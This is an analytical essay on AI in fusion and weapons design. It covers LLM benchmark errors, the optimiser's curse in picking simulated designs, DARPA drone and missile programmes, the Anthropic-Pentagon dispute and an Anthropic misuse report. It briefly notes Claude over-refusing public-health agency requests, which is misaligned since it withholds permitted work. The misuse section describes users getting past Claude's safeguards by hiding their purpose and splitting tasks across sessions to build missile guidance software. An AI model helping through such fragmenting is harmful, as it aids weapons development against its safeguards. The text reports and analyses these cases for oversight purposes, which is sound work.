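A separate test at Los Alamos suggests why an expert should look at more than the final ranking. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) asked 22 language models 250 questions about fusion and related physics. Every model did worst on numerical calculations. Depending on the model, 58 to 71 percent of these answers contained a critical error, such as a wrong equation or wrong units. The best model overall, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 69 out of 100 on the whole test and 59 on the calculations.

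These numbers do not carry over directly to MADA, because the models in the test answered from memory, while MADA leaves the heavy calculation to simulation codes. The results are most relevant to the steps that MADA's agents do themselves, such as interpreting a plot or deciding why a simulation failed. Giving the models more to read may not be enough, since access to the scientific literature helped a small model considerably but made no significant difference to GPT-5.4, one of the stronger ones. Three language models graded the answers, although the researchers checked a sample of 30 grades and agreed with all of them.

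Radha and colleagues conclude that experts must remain responsible for approving physical claims and decisions about experiments. They acknowledge that this brings human bias into the process.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Even if an agent made no mistakes of this kind, picking the highest-scoring of many simulated designs would tend to overstate how good that design is. Suppose that software generates 1,000 designs, each with a true quality of 100. The simulation is right on average, but each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 percent, so about two thirds of the scores fall between 97 and 103. The highest score will be around 110, because the engineers who pick that design are picking the one with the largest upward error, and its true quality is still 100.

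In symbols, if the true quality is $q$ and the standard deviation of the error is $\sigma$, the winner's expected score is $q + \sigma E_n$. Here $E_n$ is the expected value of the largest of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution (the usual bell curve):

$$E_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{n-1} \, dx$$

The function $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the bell curve at $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a draw falls below $x$. The formula adds up the cases in which one of the $n$ designs has error $x$ and the other $n-1$ have smaller errors.

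| Equally good candidates | Expected largest error, in standard deviations | Overstatement with a 3% error | Overstatement with a 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.7% | 3.2% |

Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Any one of the 1,000 scores, picked at random, is an unbiased estimate, but picking the highest introduces a bias, even when the simulation is good and the engineer is careful.

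Real candidates differ in quality, which reduces this effect. Suppose their true qualities also have a standard deviation of 3 percent. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.2$ percent, and the winner scores about 13.7 percent above average. On average, half of that lead is real and half is error. Choosing the top scorer is still sensible because it is probably better than most of the others, but its score is about 7 percentage points too high. If the real differences were three times as large as the errors, the overstatement would drop to about 3 points.

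Two nearly identical shapes will have nearly identical errors, so 1,000 small variations on one shape behave like a much smaller set. That reduces the selection effect, but shared errors cause another problem. If a simulation overestimates the performance of every design by 5 percent, comparing the designs won't reveal the error.

The best capsule in the ignition experiment may be an example of the curse. It scored 0.21 on the agent's measure of how strongly the fuel is compressed. In the last round the agent tried 19 slight variations on it, which scored between 0.17 and 0.20, with an average of 0.18. The agent also retested the winning capsule with exactly the same dimensions, and it scored only 0.18, losing its lead of about 15 percent over the variations. The variations' scores also jump up and down after very small changes, which again looks like noise, either in the surrogate or in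 the agent's reading of the plots.

Similar caution applies to the 10 percent improvement in the first jet experiment. If 40 designs were equally good and the simulated results had a 3 percent error, the best-scoring one would appear 6.5 percent better than average by luck alone. The 3 percent is only an illustration, and simulating similar designs in the same code would cancel some of the error. Without an estimate of the actual error, it is difficult to say how much of the 10 percent improvement would appear in a laboratory experiment.

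### What this does to a safety margin

Suppose a part must withstand a load of 100 units and all 1,000 candidate designs can actually withstand 102. With the same 3 percent error, the design that performs best in simulation will appear to withstand about 112. The engineers will think they have a margin of 12 units, about four times the simulation's standard error of 3 units. The actual margin is 2 units, less than one standard error, and ordinary variation in manufacturing could use it up.

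Even a careful designer may then make matters worse. A part that seems to have 12 units of strength to spare looks too heavy, so the software or an engineer removes material until the apparent margin is 5. The part's real strength is now below the requirement.

A reviewer can partly correct for this by asking how many candidates the software compared and how large the errors are. If it compared 1,000 candidates with errors of 3 percent, luck would produce a lead of roughly 10 percent over the other candidates. A reviewer who sees only the finalist and its score can't make this correction, because the same score would be much better evidence if engineers had simulated only one design.

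### Surrogates outside their training data

The calculation assumes that the errors are about the same size everywhere, but a surrogate's errors usually aren't. Suppose a container performs better as engineers thin its wall from 10 millimetres to 6, because it gets lighter, but buckles at 5. If the surrogate's training data stop at 6 millimetres, they contain no examples of buckling. The surrogate will probably predict that 5 millimetres is better still, and an optimiser will choose that thickness.

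Fusion capsules are prone to this problem because ignition is a threshold, and a small change can determine whether a capsule ignites. A standard neural network isn't built to conserve mass or energy, so its predictions can look plausible but be physically impossible. Failed simulations may make it worse, because if they are left out of the training data, the surrogate learns least about the designs that are hardest to simulate. Radha and colleagues describe a similar bias in the scientific literature on fusion, where failed experiments often go unpublished.

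Engineers normally measure a surrogate's accuracy by setting aside some simulations and checking its predictions against them. This is a useful measure of the average error over typical designs. But an optimiser looks for an exceptional design, often at the edge of the permitted range, and the error for that design could be several times larger. To measure it, engineers have to run new simulations close to the design the optimiser chooses.

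### Checking with fresh data

The check must come from data that the optimiser never used. Scoring the winning design again with the same surrogate can expose a misread plot, but it would repeat any error in the surrogate that made the design look better than it is. A full simulation is a better check because it exposes mistakes the surrogate made in imitating it. But it can't expose the simulation's own mistakes, which the surrogate also learned. If both treat a bumpy capsule as a perfect sphere, their results will agree and the comparison won't reveal the error.

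Checking the designs can also reintroduce selection bias. If engineers run the 20 best designs through the full simulation and choose the top scorer, they remove much of the surrogate's error but again pick the highest of 20 noisy scores. With 20 equally good designs, that alone inflates the winner's score by 1.87 standard deviations of the full simulation's error. The same happens if a prototype fails a test, the agent adjusts the design, and the team repeats the test until something passes, because the test has become part of the search. It is cleaner to fix the design first, write down the predicted result, and then carry out a test whose outcome played no part in the choice.

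MADA could make such checks easier. It already runs simulations with little human effort, so a researcher could have it finish every search with full simulations of the best design and those close to it. A few dozen extra runs would add little to the 3,000 used to train the surrogate.

### Better simulations and physical tests

Supporters of AI design can fairly reply that the cure for simulation error is better simulation, backed up by experiments, and the arithmetic largely supports this. Cutting the error from 3 percent to 1 percent reduces the overstatement for 1,000 candidates from 9.7 to 3.2 percent. Increasing the candidates from 1,000 to a million raises the expected largest error only from 3.24 to about 4.86 standard deviations. A laboratory that searched a thousand times more designs with a simulation three times as accurate would therefore have less overstatement than before, and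 probably a better design.

Physical tests can reveal errors that every simulation shares. Radha and colleagues point out that fusion researchers can check a model's predictions at existing facilities, although the experiments are expensive and infrequent. For something cheap, such as a plastic drone wing, engineers can break ten copies in an afternoon. Physical testing helps least with nuclear warheads, because the United States no longer explodes them, so no test can check the complete design.

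## AI design in drone, missile and warship programmes

Engineers can test a complete drone or conventional missile, unlike a nuclear warhead, so non-nuclear programmes should offer better evidence of whether software-generated designs work. The main public examples are a Pentagon research programme on uncrewed vehicles, American cruise missiles with printed airframes, and Chinese work on warships and fighter jets. In all of them, the AI's documented contribution is narrower than the phrase "AI design" suggests.

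### DARPA's co-designers for drones and underwater vehicles

In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, launched a programme called Symbiotic Design for Cyber Physical Systems. A cyber-physical system is a machine, such as a drone, whose software and hardware depend closely on each other. In the launch announcement, the programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, called current design methods "largely manual, costly, and inefficient" (DARPA, 2019). He wanted to cut the time between first idea and deployment from years to months.

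Neema's research conference slides, *Symbiotic Design for Cyber Physical Systems* (2020), describe how engineers usually design a drone. They give areas such as structure, control and manufacturing to separate teams, then assemble the pieces and test them. But the choices affect each other. A bigger battery needs stronger arms to carry it, the arms add weight, and the extra weight calls for bigger motors, which drain the battery faster. DARPA's programme page, also titled *Symbiotic Design for Cyber Physical Systems*, adds that engineers short of time stick to familiar designs. DARPA hoped that people would supply intuition across fields while AI "co-designers" searched the unfamiliar options.

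The programme also aimed to produce designs that are "correct by construction", meaning that the design method ensures that the result meets its specification. If that worked, an approver could rely on the method and spend less time looking for errors in each design. The assurance would still depend on the quality of the specification and the physics models.

DARPA gave its contractors common problems to solve. *Symbiotic Design for Cyber Physical Systems*, from the University of Pennsylvania's xLab, describes a design challenge in which teams had to create drones automatically for missions that tested agility, endurance and accuracy. Southwest Research Institute (SwRI, 2020) says it received $7.2 million over four years to develop an air taxi problem for testing the AI systems. Other researchers worked on hulls for uncrewed underwater vehicles. None of these tasks involved designing a weapon,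 although DARPA lists weapon systems among the machines it had in mind.

The clearest account of what the AI did comes from SRI International, a research institute that took part. In *Design of Unmanned Air Vehicles Using Transformer Surrogate Models* (2022), Cobb, Roy and colleagues started with a conventional program that assembles random drones from hubs, arms, motors, propellers and wings. It can generate hundreds of thousands of designs within minutes, but most can't fly. The researchers ran 6,352 through a flight simulation, which took 4 to 10 minutes each, and found that 794 could hover. They trained a neural network on the results to predict whether a new design would hover, then used it to narrow another 100,000 designs to 21,800. They simulated 6,621 of those, and half could hover, compared with one in eight before.

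The "AI Designer" system used AI to filter drone designs, but the designs themselves came from a random generator that people had written. At four minutes each, simulating all 100,000 designs would have taken 278 days of computing. Simulating only the 21,800 that passed the filter would take 61 days, or about 78 including the simulations needed to train the network.

The network was 93.6 percent accurate, but a program that labelled every drone "can't hover" would have scored 87.5 percent. At its normal setting, the network rejected more than a third of the drones that could hover. Cobb and colleagues therefore loosened the setting so that it accepted 88 percent of them, along with many that could not hover. At those rates, about 1,500 of the drones it rejected could have hovered. Like the tougher missile fin, they were dropped before anyone saw them, but here the researchers published the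 error rates, so a reader can estimate how many were lost.

One surviving design had 13 propellers and hovered for 204 seconds in simulation. The generator's designs are not necessarily structurally sound, so it might not hold together. Cobb and colleagues say that prototypes and real-world safety checks come after the stage their work covers.

A later SRI system gave the AI a larger role. In *AGENT*, Samplawski, Cobb and Jha (2025) trained a small language model to write drone designs and predict their performance. It learned from *AircraftVerse* (2023), a public collection of 27,714 drone designs with simulated results, funded by DARPA and the Air Force. The model predicted a drone's mass almost perfectly but was poor at predicting flight. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the version with the fullest training scored 0.99 for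 mass, 0.42 for hover time and 0.25 for distance. It also had trouble meeting requested hover times. Designs meant to hover for 100 seconds averaged 197 seconds in simulation, and those meant to hover for 250 seconds averaged 201. With only 220 million parameters, the model is tiny by current standards, so these scores are a poor guide to what a frontier model could do with the same data.

For underwater vehicles, *Sample-Efficient and Surrogate-Based Design Optimization of Underwater Vehicle Hulls* (2023) reports that a surrogate model made the search for a low-drag hull about 100 times faster, with comparable accuracy. The project summary *DARPA SDCPS*, by a researcher who posts as vardhah, also lists a 46 percent cut in drag and an average surrogate error of 1.85 percent. As with the fusion capsules, a low average error is weak evidence that the surrogate is accurate for the one hull the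 optimiser picks.

All these results come from simulation. DARPA lists the programme as complete, but its page gives no results from flight or water tests. An entry on the programme from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), *SDCPS* (2023), repeats DARPA's aims and contains no assessment. Anyone can download the drone data and check the science in some detail, but there is no sign that an official ever had to approve one of the designs for use.

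### Printed cruise missiles

Divergent Technologies, a company near Los Angeles, prints metal structures for cars, aircraft and missiles. Axios' *America's arsenal of tomorrow* (2026) describes a visit to its factory, where a printer the size of a shipping container was building a cruise-missile airframe from aluminium and other metals. Each printer can make hundreds of these airframes a year. Axios calls the printer "AI-driven", but the term refers to manufacturing and doesn't indicate who designed the missile.

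The best-documented example is the Rapidly Adaptable Affordable Cruise Missile (RAACM), which is about the size of a 500-pound bomb. CoAspire, a missile contractor, developed it under an Air Force contract, and Divergent supplied the fuselages, wings and fins. Divergent (2025) claimed that the missile took 16 weeks to go from the start of design to its first flight. The schedule called for the first parts within 10 weeks and complete missiles in ground testing within 14. The trade website 3D Printing Industry also gives 14 weeks for the flight test, apparently because it merged ground testing and the first flight into one step.

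Company statements describe the AI's role only in general terms. According to Eureka's *Divergent Delivers the RAACM Adaptable Cruise Missile Structures*, the companies developed structures using a production system that draws on "AI-driven design". That could mean that software reduced the weight of a wing an engineer had already drawn, or that it proposed the whole wing. Lockheed Martin's *Scaling Innovation*, about another partnership with Divergent, describes combining Lockheed's aeronautical expertise with the system, which suggests that engineers there still do much of the designing. At most, these statements credit the AI with work on the missile's structure, not its guidance, engine or warhead, so it would be wrong to call RAACM an AI-designed missile.

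The flight is better evidence than a simulation, but the public assessment of it comes from the companies. According to their announcement as Defense and Munitions printed it, the test "met customer and programmatic requirements". In 3D Printing Industry's version, the missile met "all technical and operational requirements", which is a much stronger claim. A customer may require only that a prototype fly stably on its first flight, which is much less demanding than operational testing. The Air Force was the customer, so its programme office presumably judged the flight, and that office's findings would be better evidence than a press release.

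The schedule also left little time for review. If ground testing started in week 14 and the missile flew in week 16, engineers had two weeks to find a problem, fix it and test again. That may be enough for a prototype flown over an empty range. It would be more worrying if the Air Force later treated the short schedule as proof that the design didn't need a longer review.

Divergent's other government connections show interest in the company rather than approval of a design. In June 2025, Divergent announced that it had a place on an Air Force contract for advanced weapons. The contract is worth up to $46 billion across many companies, and a place on it makes a company eligible for orders but does not certify its designs. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth toured Divergent's factory in January 2026.

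3D Printing Industry reports that the Missile Defense Agency, which develops defences against incoming missiles, has an Advanced Research Program that uses 3D printing, AI and machine learning to develop missile systems quickly and continually, with $42.1 million in the budget for fiscal year 2026. The article treats Divergent's system as a separate effort, so the budget does not show that the agency uses it. The $42.1 million is planned spending, and the article names no missile that the programme has designed, built or tested.

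### A Chinese warship's wiring diagrams

In a 2023 South China Morning Post article, *In China, AI warship designer did nearly a year's work*, Chen reported that AI had designed a warship's electrical layout in about a day, a job that took people 300 times longer. The researchers, from the China Ship Design and Research Centre, said the AI completed more than 400 tasks with "100 per cent accuracy" and was ready for use in engineering.

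The story appears to be based on *Ship electrical layout method using piror rules and deep neural networks* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2024; the typo is in the English title given by the journal). The paper appeared in the same journal, and its corresponding author is Luo Wei, whom Chen names as the team's leader. A defence research grant paid for the work. The printed version came out in March 2024, presumably after an online release.

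The software described in the abstract draws the diagram of a warship's electrical system from a given list of connections, which is a much smaller job than designing the system. If the list shows that a switchboard feeds a pump through a certain breaker, the software places the three symbols on the page and routes the lines between them. Rules taken from existing diagrams produce a first draft, which a neural network then adjusts.

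Huang and colleagues tried the method on seven typical drawings from one type of ship. In a larger test, the software finished the lines on 99.1 percent of drawings within 10 seconds, a measure of speed, not accuracy. The abstract contains neither the comparison with 300 days of human work nor the claim of perfect accuracy. Both may come from the full paper or from interviews. At 10 seconds each, 400 drawings would take just over an hour, so finishing in a day is believable. The 300-day figure is harder to judge without knowing what the human team had to do in that time.

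The method also works only when the connections form a tree, in which power branches outwards and never loops back, or when engineers can convert them into one. Vital equipment on warships often has a second power supply in case of damage, and this backup can create loops.

The abstract doesn't describe any check by human engineers. Unlike a missile wing, a wiring diagram can easily be checked against a known right answer. A simple program can confirm that the drawing contains every connection on the list and no others. It would miss a mistake in the list itself, so somebody still has to review the circuit. The journal's peer reviewers assessed the method, but whether the navy accepted any of the drawings is not public.

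More recent news suggests that automated ship design is still at an early stage in China. China Daily's *Largest shipbuilder exploring automated design* (2026) reports that China State Shipbuilding Corporation has begun exploring the use of AI. A senior engineer there said that gathering the company's data and training AI on them was "fraught with difficulties". He works on merchant ships, though, and the naval institutes may be further ahead.

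### Language models at Chinese aircraft institutes

There is less evidence for the claims about fighter jets. In *Aviation expert confirms DeepSeek usage to design, review Chinese fighter jets*, Dougherty relays comments from Wang Yongqing, a lead designer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, which has worked on the J-35 stealth fighter. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose language models anyone can download and run. Wang said the technology was providing new ideas for aerospace research. In the comments, which came from press interviews in 2025, Wang did not identify any part of an aircraft that the model had designed.

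The more concrete benefit in these reports is less paperwork. NDTV's *China Using DeepSeek's AI Model To Develop Advanced Warplanes* describes a reduction in tedious review tasks, and Asia Times mentions less time spent on technical reviews. If these reviews involve checking design documents, the AI is doing part of the work meant to catch mistakes. It might find errors that a tired engineer would miss, but it might also encourage engineers to skim whatever it has passed. The reports give no error rates that would show which is happening.

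According to MiGFlug's *The J-36's Designers Have a Warning About AI* (2026), Zhang Xianzhe, an engineer at the Chengdu institute that designed the J-20 stealth fighter, warned in a June 2026 paper that language models invent aircraft specifications and get radar frequencies wrong. MiGFlug, an aviation website, took this from the South China Morning Post, so the account is third-hand. MiGFlug presents the paper as a call to verify the models' output, not as a case against using them.

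Zhang writes about intelligence on foreign weapons, which shapes the requirements for a new aircraft. Suppose a model gives the wrong frequency for an enemy radar, and engineers shape a stealth fighter to evade radar at that frequency. The fighter could pass every verification test because it would meet its specification. Engineers could find the mistake in the specification only by checking the radar data against a reliable source.

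Some design software reported as "AI" may not use AI. Asia Times ran an article about "AI-powered design" for the J-36 fighter, based on software from the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center. The software calculates how changes in hundreds of variables affect stealth, aerodynamics and propulsion, and the computing load does not grow as engineers add variables. The method is valuable, but as described it uses calculus and no machine learning. The researchers demonstrated it on the X-47B, an American drone that the US Navy had cancelled. The article also applies the AI label loosely to an American aircraft, repeating a claim that AI optimised the design process for the B-21 bomber.

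Chinese researchers are also building design agents. In *Knowledge-Driven Aerodynamic Design Agent for Supercritical Airfoils*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed one for wing sections suited to flight close to the speed of sound. They found that training the language model on the specific task mattered much more than whether the prompts were in Chinese or English. An institute that designs fighters could use this capability, but such wing sections are common on airliners, and the paper doesn't show that any fighter institute has used it.

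### How much each programme discloses about review

DARPA's contractors have disclosed the most. They published designs, methods and unflattering error rates, but they were doing research, and nobody had to decide whether troops could safely use the results. RAACM has flown, but the public has only a schedule and the companies' own assessment. The Chinese naval institute published a method and a small test, but did not say who accepts the drawings for a ship. The evidence on the fighters consists of interviews and a third-hand account of a warning from an engineer who apparently has reason to distrust the tools.

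Programmes therefore tend to disclose less as their hardware gets closer to combat. The nuclear laboratories have likewise published far more about MADA's fusion capsules than about how people chose the design of Aires Tide. As a result, most public evidence on AI design comes from work in which little depended on whether anyone approved the design.

Much of this secrecy is reasonable. Knowing a missile's range or the weak points of its airframe would help an enemy, and a company like Divergent has commercial reasons to protect its software. But some facts about a review would do little to help an enemy or a competitor, such as whether the reviewers worked independently of the design team, how many candidate designs the software compared, and whether engineers froze the design before the final test or kept changing it until a version passed. The Air Force could also say how many RAACM airframes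 engineers broke in ground tests before the first flight without revealing the missile's range.

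## When the AI company is the check: military licences and an armed group in Yemen

Even when a weapons programme keeps its reviews secret, the outside company that supplies its AI model may be close to the design work. The company trains the model to refuse some requests, sets terms that customers must accept, and can sometimes see what they type. It could therefore act as an extra reviewer, and it may be the only reviewer for users who answer to no government. How much the company can do depends largely on where the model runs.

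### What a supplier can see on a classified network

In Aires Tide, the supplier could probably see almost nothing, because the laboratories ran the model on isolated computers. In War on the Rocks, Williams does not explain which requests the model's safeguards block, and the licence does not seem to be public.

A lawsuit over a different model, Anthropic's Claude, reveals more about such arrangements. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that neither side disputed. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs separate software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and requires users to agree to a usage policy.

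In Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, the second layer is much weaker. Software still records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything. The usage policy is "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic can't enforce it technically or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. If a missile designer broke the rules, Anthropic would probably find out only if someone told it.

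The remaining check is the model's training, which stays with it on any computer, so a model trained to refuse questions about explosives will refuse them on an isolated network too. But this form of review is imprecise. In 2025 the commercial Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to fix the problem. Refusals also don't catch ordinary engineering mistakes, because a request to design a fin looks the same whether or not the resulting fin is too thin.

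### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each wanted

In January 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". On 1 May the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon, announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that it had agreed to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) quotes the announcement as covering "lawful operational use", with aims such as combining data and supporting decisions in combat. The quoted aims do not include weapon design. "Lawful operational use" might still cover it, but it is hard to tell without the contracts. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) raised concerns about misuse of the tools and about what Congress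 and the public learn of their use.

Anthropic was not on the list. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon had told it to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to comply. It refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

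Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has since described the disagreement more broadly, telling CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms also rule out "weapons development", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic's public policy does prohibit weapons design. But the Pentagon worked under a looser policy, and the two restrictions that ended the talks would not have stopped an engineer from using Claude to shape a missile's fins. Michael may have meant the public policy or an earlier stage of the negotiations. The court's order gives only examples of what the looser policy allowed, and weapons design is not one of them, so that policy may still have restricted it until late in the talks.

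The final disagreement was therefore about how the military would use AI in the field. In a February statement, Anthropic called today's systems "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", a phrase that refers to AI inside a weapon. It is less clear whether the restriction would stop an engineer from using Claude to write targeting software for such a weapon.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department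 of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court does not appear to have decided by early December 2026. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

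The second designation still stands. Contractors that rely on Claude for government work risk violating their contracts, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Michael says Anthropic's return to the Pentagon is not up for discussion.

### Lawful uses and known limits

The government's supporters argue that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to voters. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. In design work, for example, a contractor might spend two years designing a missile with one company's model before the company changes its terms. The engineers could then lose the tool they need to rerun the design agent's trials and explain its choices to a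 reviewer.

Anthropic accepts much of this. It wrote in March that no private company should take part in operational decisions. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael in an email that the company's proposed limits came from understanding its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". That reasoning fits the restriction on autonomous weapons better than the one on surveillance, where Anthropic's case was partly that existing law had not kept up with AI. Elected representatives should decide whether to change the law.

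A supplier also knows less about classified design work than this argument suggests. If it can't see the requests or the results, it has to rely on tests on other tasks. After a year of using a model on vehicle structures, the nuclear laboratories might know more about the model's mistakes in that work than the company that trained it.

Still, permission for "all lawful uses" does not ensure that the military knows what a model does badly. It can be lawful to calculate the strength of a missile's fin with a model that often gets such calculations wrong. The official who approves the missile needs to know about that weakness, whoever has the final say over how the military uses the model. A contract could require the supplier to disclose known failures without giving it a veto. Anthropic says it offered to work with the Pentagon on making its systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon did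 not accept.

The appeals court's reasoning makes it riskier for a supplier to refuse. According to the law firm, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates, and it also cited past refusals. A supplier also relies on its ability to train and update a model to act as a check. A company that wants military business now has a reason to train its models to refuse less. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Michael has also endorsed export controls as a way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

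The Pentagon's worry about depending on a supplier is reasonable, but Anthropic's restrictions had not troubled it before. It gave the company a top secret facility clearance while the restrictions were in force. Eight other companies are also on its classified networks, so if one supplier refuses work, that work is more likely to move elsewhere than to stop.

### A missile programme with no official reviewer

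Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a cell in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. The cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human software engineers to develop guidance and control software. The Houthi movement controls most of northern Yemen, but Anthropic does not name the group behind the cell.

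Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The users hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. The report gives no success rate for this tactic in Yemen. In an unrelated Iranian hacking case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the user broke the work into smaller pieces.

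Anthropic says it found the cell through internal investigations into suspected weapons development. It does not say what prompted them or how long the cell had been active. It banned the associated accounts and shared information with governments and other companies. It has also launched software to detect requests about weapons development and high-yield explosives.

The cell test-fired a rocket, and its users came back within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong, so Anthropic infers that the test failed. The company has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon, and it acknowledges that it could see only part of the wider programme. Press accounts such as The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* attribute the claims to Anthropic, so they do not independently confirm them. Anthropic has an interest in showing that it catches misuse,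 although admitting that Claude helped a missile programme also reflects badly on the company.

How much difference Claude made is also uncertain. The security researcher Bruce Schneier expects more cases like this one in *Using AI for Weapons Development* (2026). A reader replied that guidance of this sort was a project for second-year undergraduates, and that student rocket clubs do similar work. Anthropic says that the users in its weapons cases already had expertise and hardware. The reader is probably right about the simple rocket, but a 2,000-kilometre missile is well beyond a student club. Even for the rocket, Claude could save a small group a lot of time by replacing several programmers.

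### One Claude checking another

The cell ran several copies of Claude at once. One wrote code, another did research, and a third reviewed the first one's code. In an official programme, an engineer outside the design team might review the code.

A second copy can be useful. It starts without the first one's train of thought, and its instructions are to find faults. But both copies learned from the same training, so they are likely to share some misconceptions. Suppose the first copy makes $m$ mistakes, a share $s$ of them comes from misconceptions that the reviewer shares and never notices, and each round of review independently catches a fraction $c$ of the rest. After $k$ rounds, the number left is

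$$m\left[s + (1-s)(1-c)^k\right]$$

Suppose the cell's code contains 20 mistakes, and the AI reviewer misses 10 of them because it makes the same mistakes itself. If it catches 80 percent of the rest, 12 mistakes remain after one round. An unrelated reviewer that caught 80 percent of all 20 would leave 4. More rounds with the first reviewer help less and less, and they never remove the 10 shared mistakes. These figures are invented, and nobody has published error rates for the cell's code. A different company's model might share fewer mistakes, and a physical test doesn't depend on any model's judgment.

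We can learn little about the quality of the review from the rocket's apparent failure, which may have had nothing to do with the software. The reviewing copy also checked only whether the code worked, not whether the rocket was safe to launch or lawful to use.

In another case in the report, AI review fed into an official process. A user in China, whom Anthropic links to a defence manufacturer, had Claude write a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system. After each draft, Claude criticised the proposal as a hostile expert would, and the user revised it in response. The revisions may have improved the system, but they may also have removed weak passages that would have led a human reviewer to ask questions. Like a prototype that engineers adjust until it passes a test, the proposal was revised to answer Claude's criticism, so the final draft's ability to withstand that criticism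 is weak evidence that the design is good.

### Requests without tests

Anthropic seems to have learned of the rocket launch only because the users asked about it. If the rocket had flown well, the users would have had less reason to return, and the company might never have known. An AI company sees what people ask for but has to guess what they built, while an official at a test range can watch the missile fly but may never see the requests that shaped its design.

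Users' requests can give an AI company valuable information about weapons, especially those that no government reviews. In one of the Russian cases, a small freelance team used Claude to build software for a drone swarm. An onboard model could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. The team tested the system in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic could see enough of the work to recognise that Claude was helping to design a weapon and that the weapon itself used AI.

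But stricter filters would also block rocket clubs and legitimate engineers, and determined users can regain access or use other models. In a biology case in the same report, the operator of a reselling service regained access within days of a ban and used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Another user in China, who was building software to plan attacks on air defences, ran a separate model on an internal network alongside Claude.

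Before Anthropic banned it, the Yemeni cell had also prepared for losing access to Claude by building simulation tools that work offline. The ban ended Claude's help with programming, but it did not remove these tools, and Anthropic cannot see any further work the cell does with them.

Official programmes routinely work offline, but they can still keep records. Claude Gov's risk scores exist even though Anthropic can't read them, and a laboratory could save every request and answer from a design project. A government reviewer with access to those records could compare the requests with the test results, which neither the supplier nor an official at the test range can do alone. A supplier without that access could also reasonably argue that it should not be held responsible for a faulty design, whatever contractors' legal liability turns out to be.

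## Safety sign-off and testing in US weapons programmes

The cell in Yemen fired its rocket without an official reviewer. In a US programme, an official must formally accept the danger to the launch crew before the crew goes near the rocket. This procedure comes from the military standard MIL-STD-882, which applies to every kind of weapon system. It would therefore cover a missile that AI helped to design, but not the AI itself.

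### How the standard rates a hazard

The current edition of the standard is MIL-STD-882E, published as the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) and first amended in September 2023. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists the amended version as current, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a set of local safety rules, still referred to it in May 2026. By 2024 a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, according to slides published by NDIA, an association of defence companies, and a new edition was under discussion. The Air Force, which maintains the standard, does not appear to have issued one. The details below follow the 2012 text.

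Engineers first list the hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to unintended death, injury or damage, whether to troops, the public or the environment. They then rate each hazard for severity and probability. A catastrophic accident could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could leave someone partly disabled for life, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. Marginal accidents cost someone a working day or more, or at least $100,000, and negligible ones do less harm than that. Probability runs from frequent to improbable over the life of a single item. The two ratings together give a risk level:

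| Probability (example range over an item's life) | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
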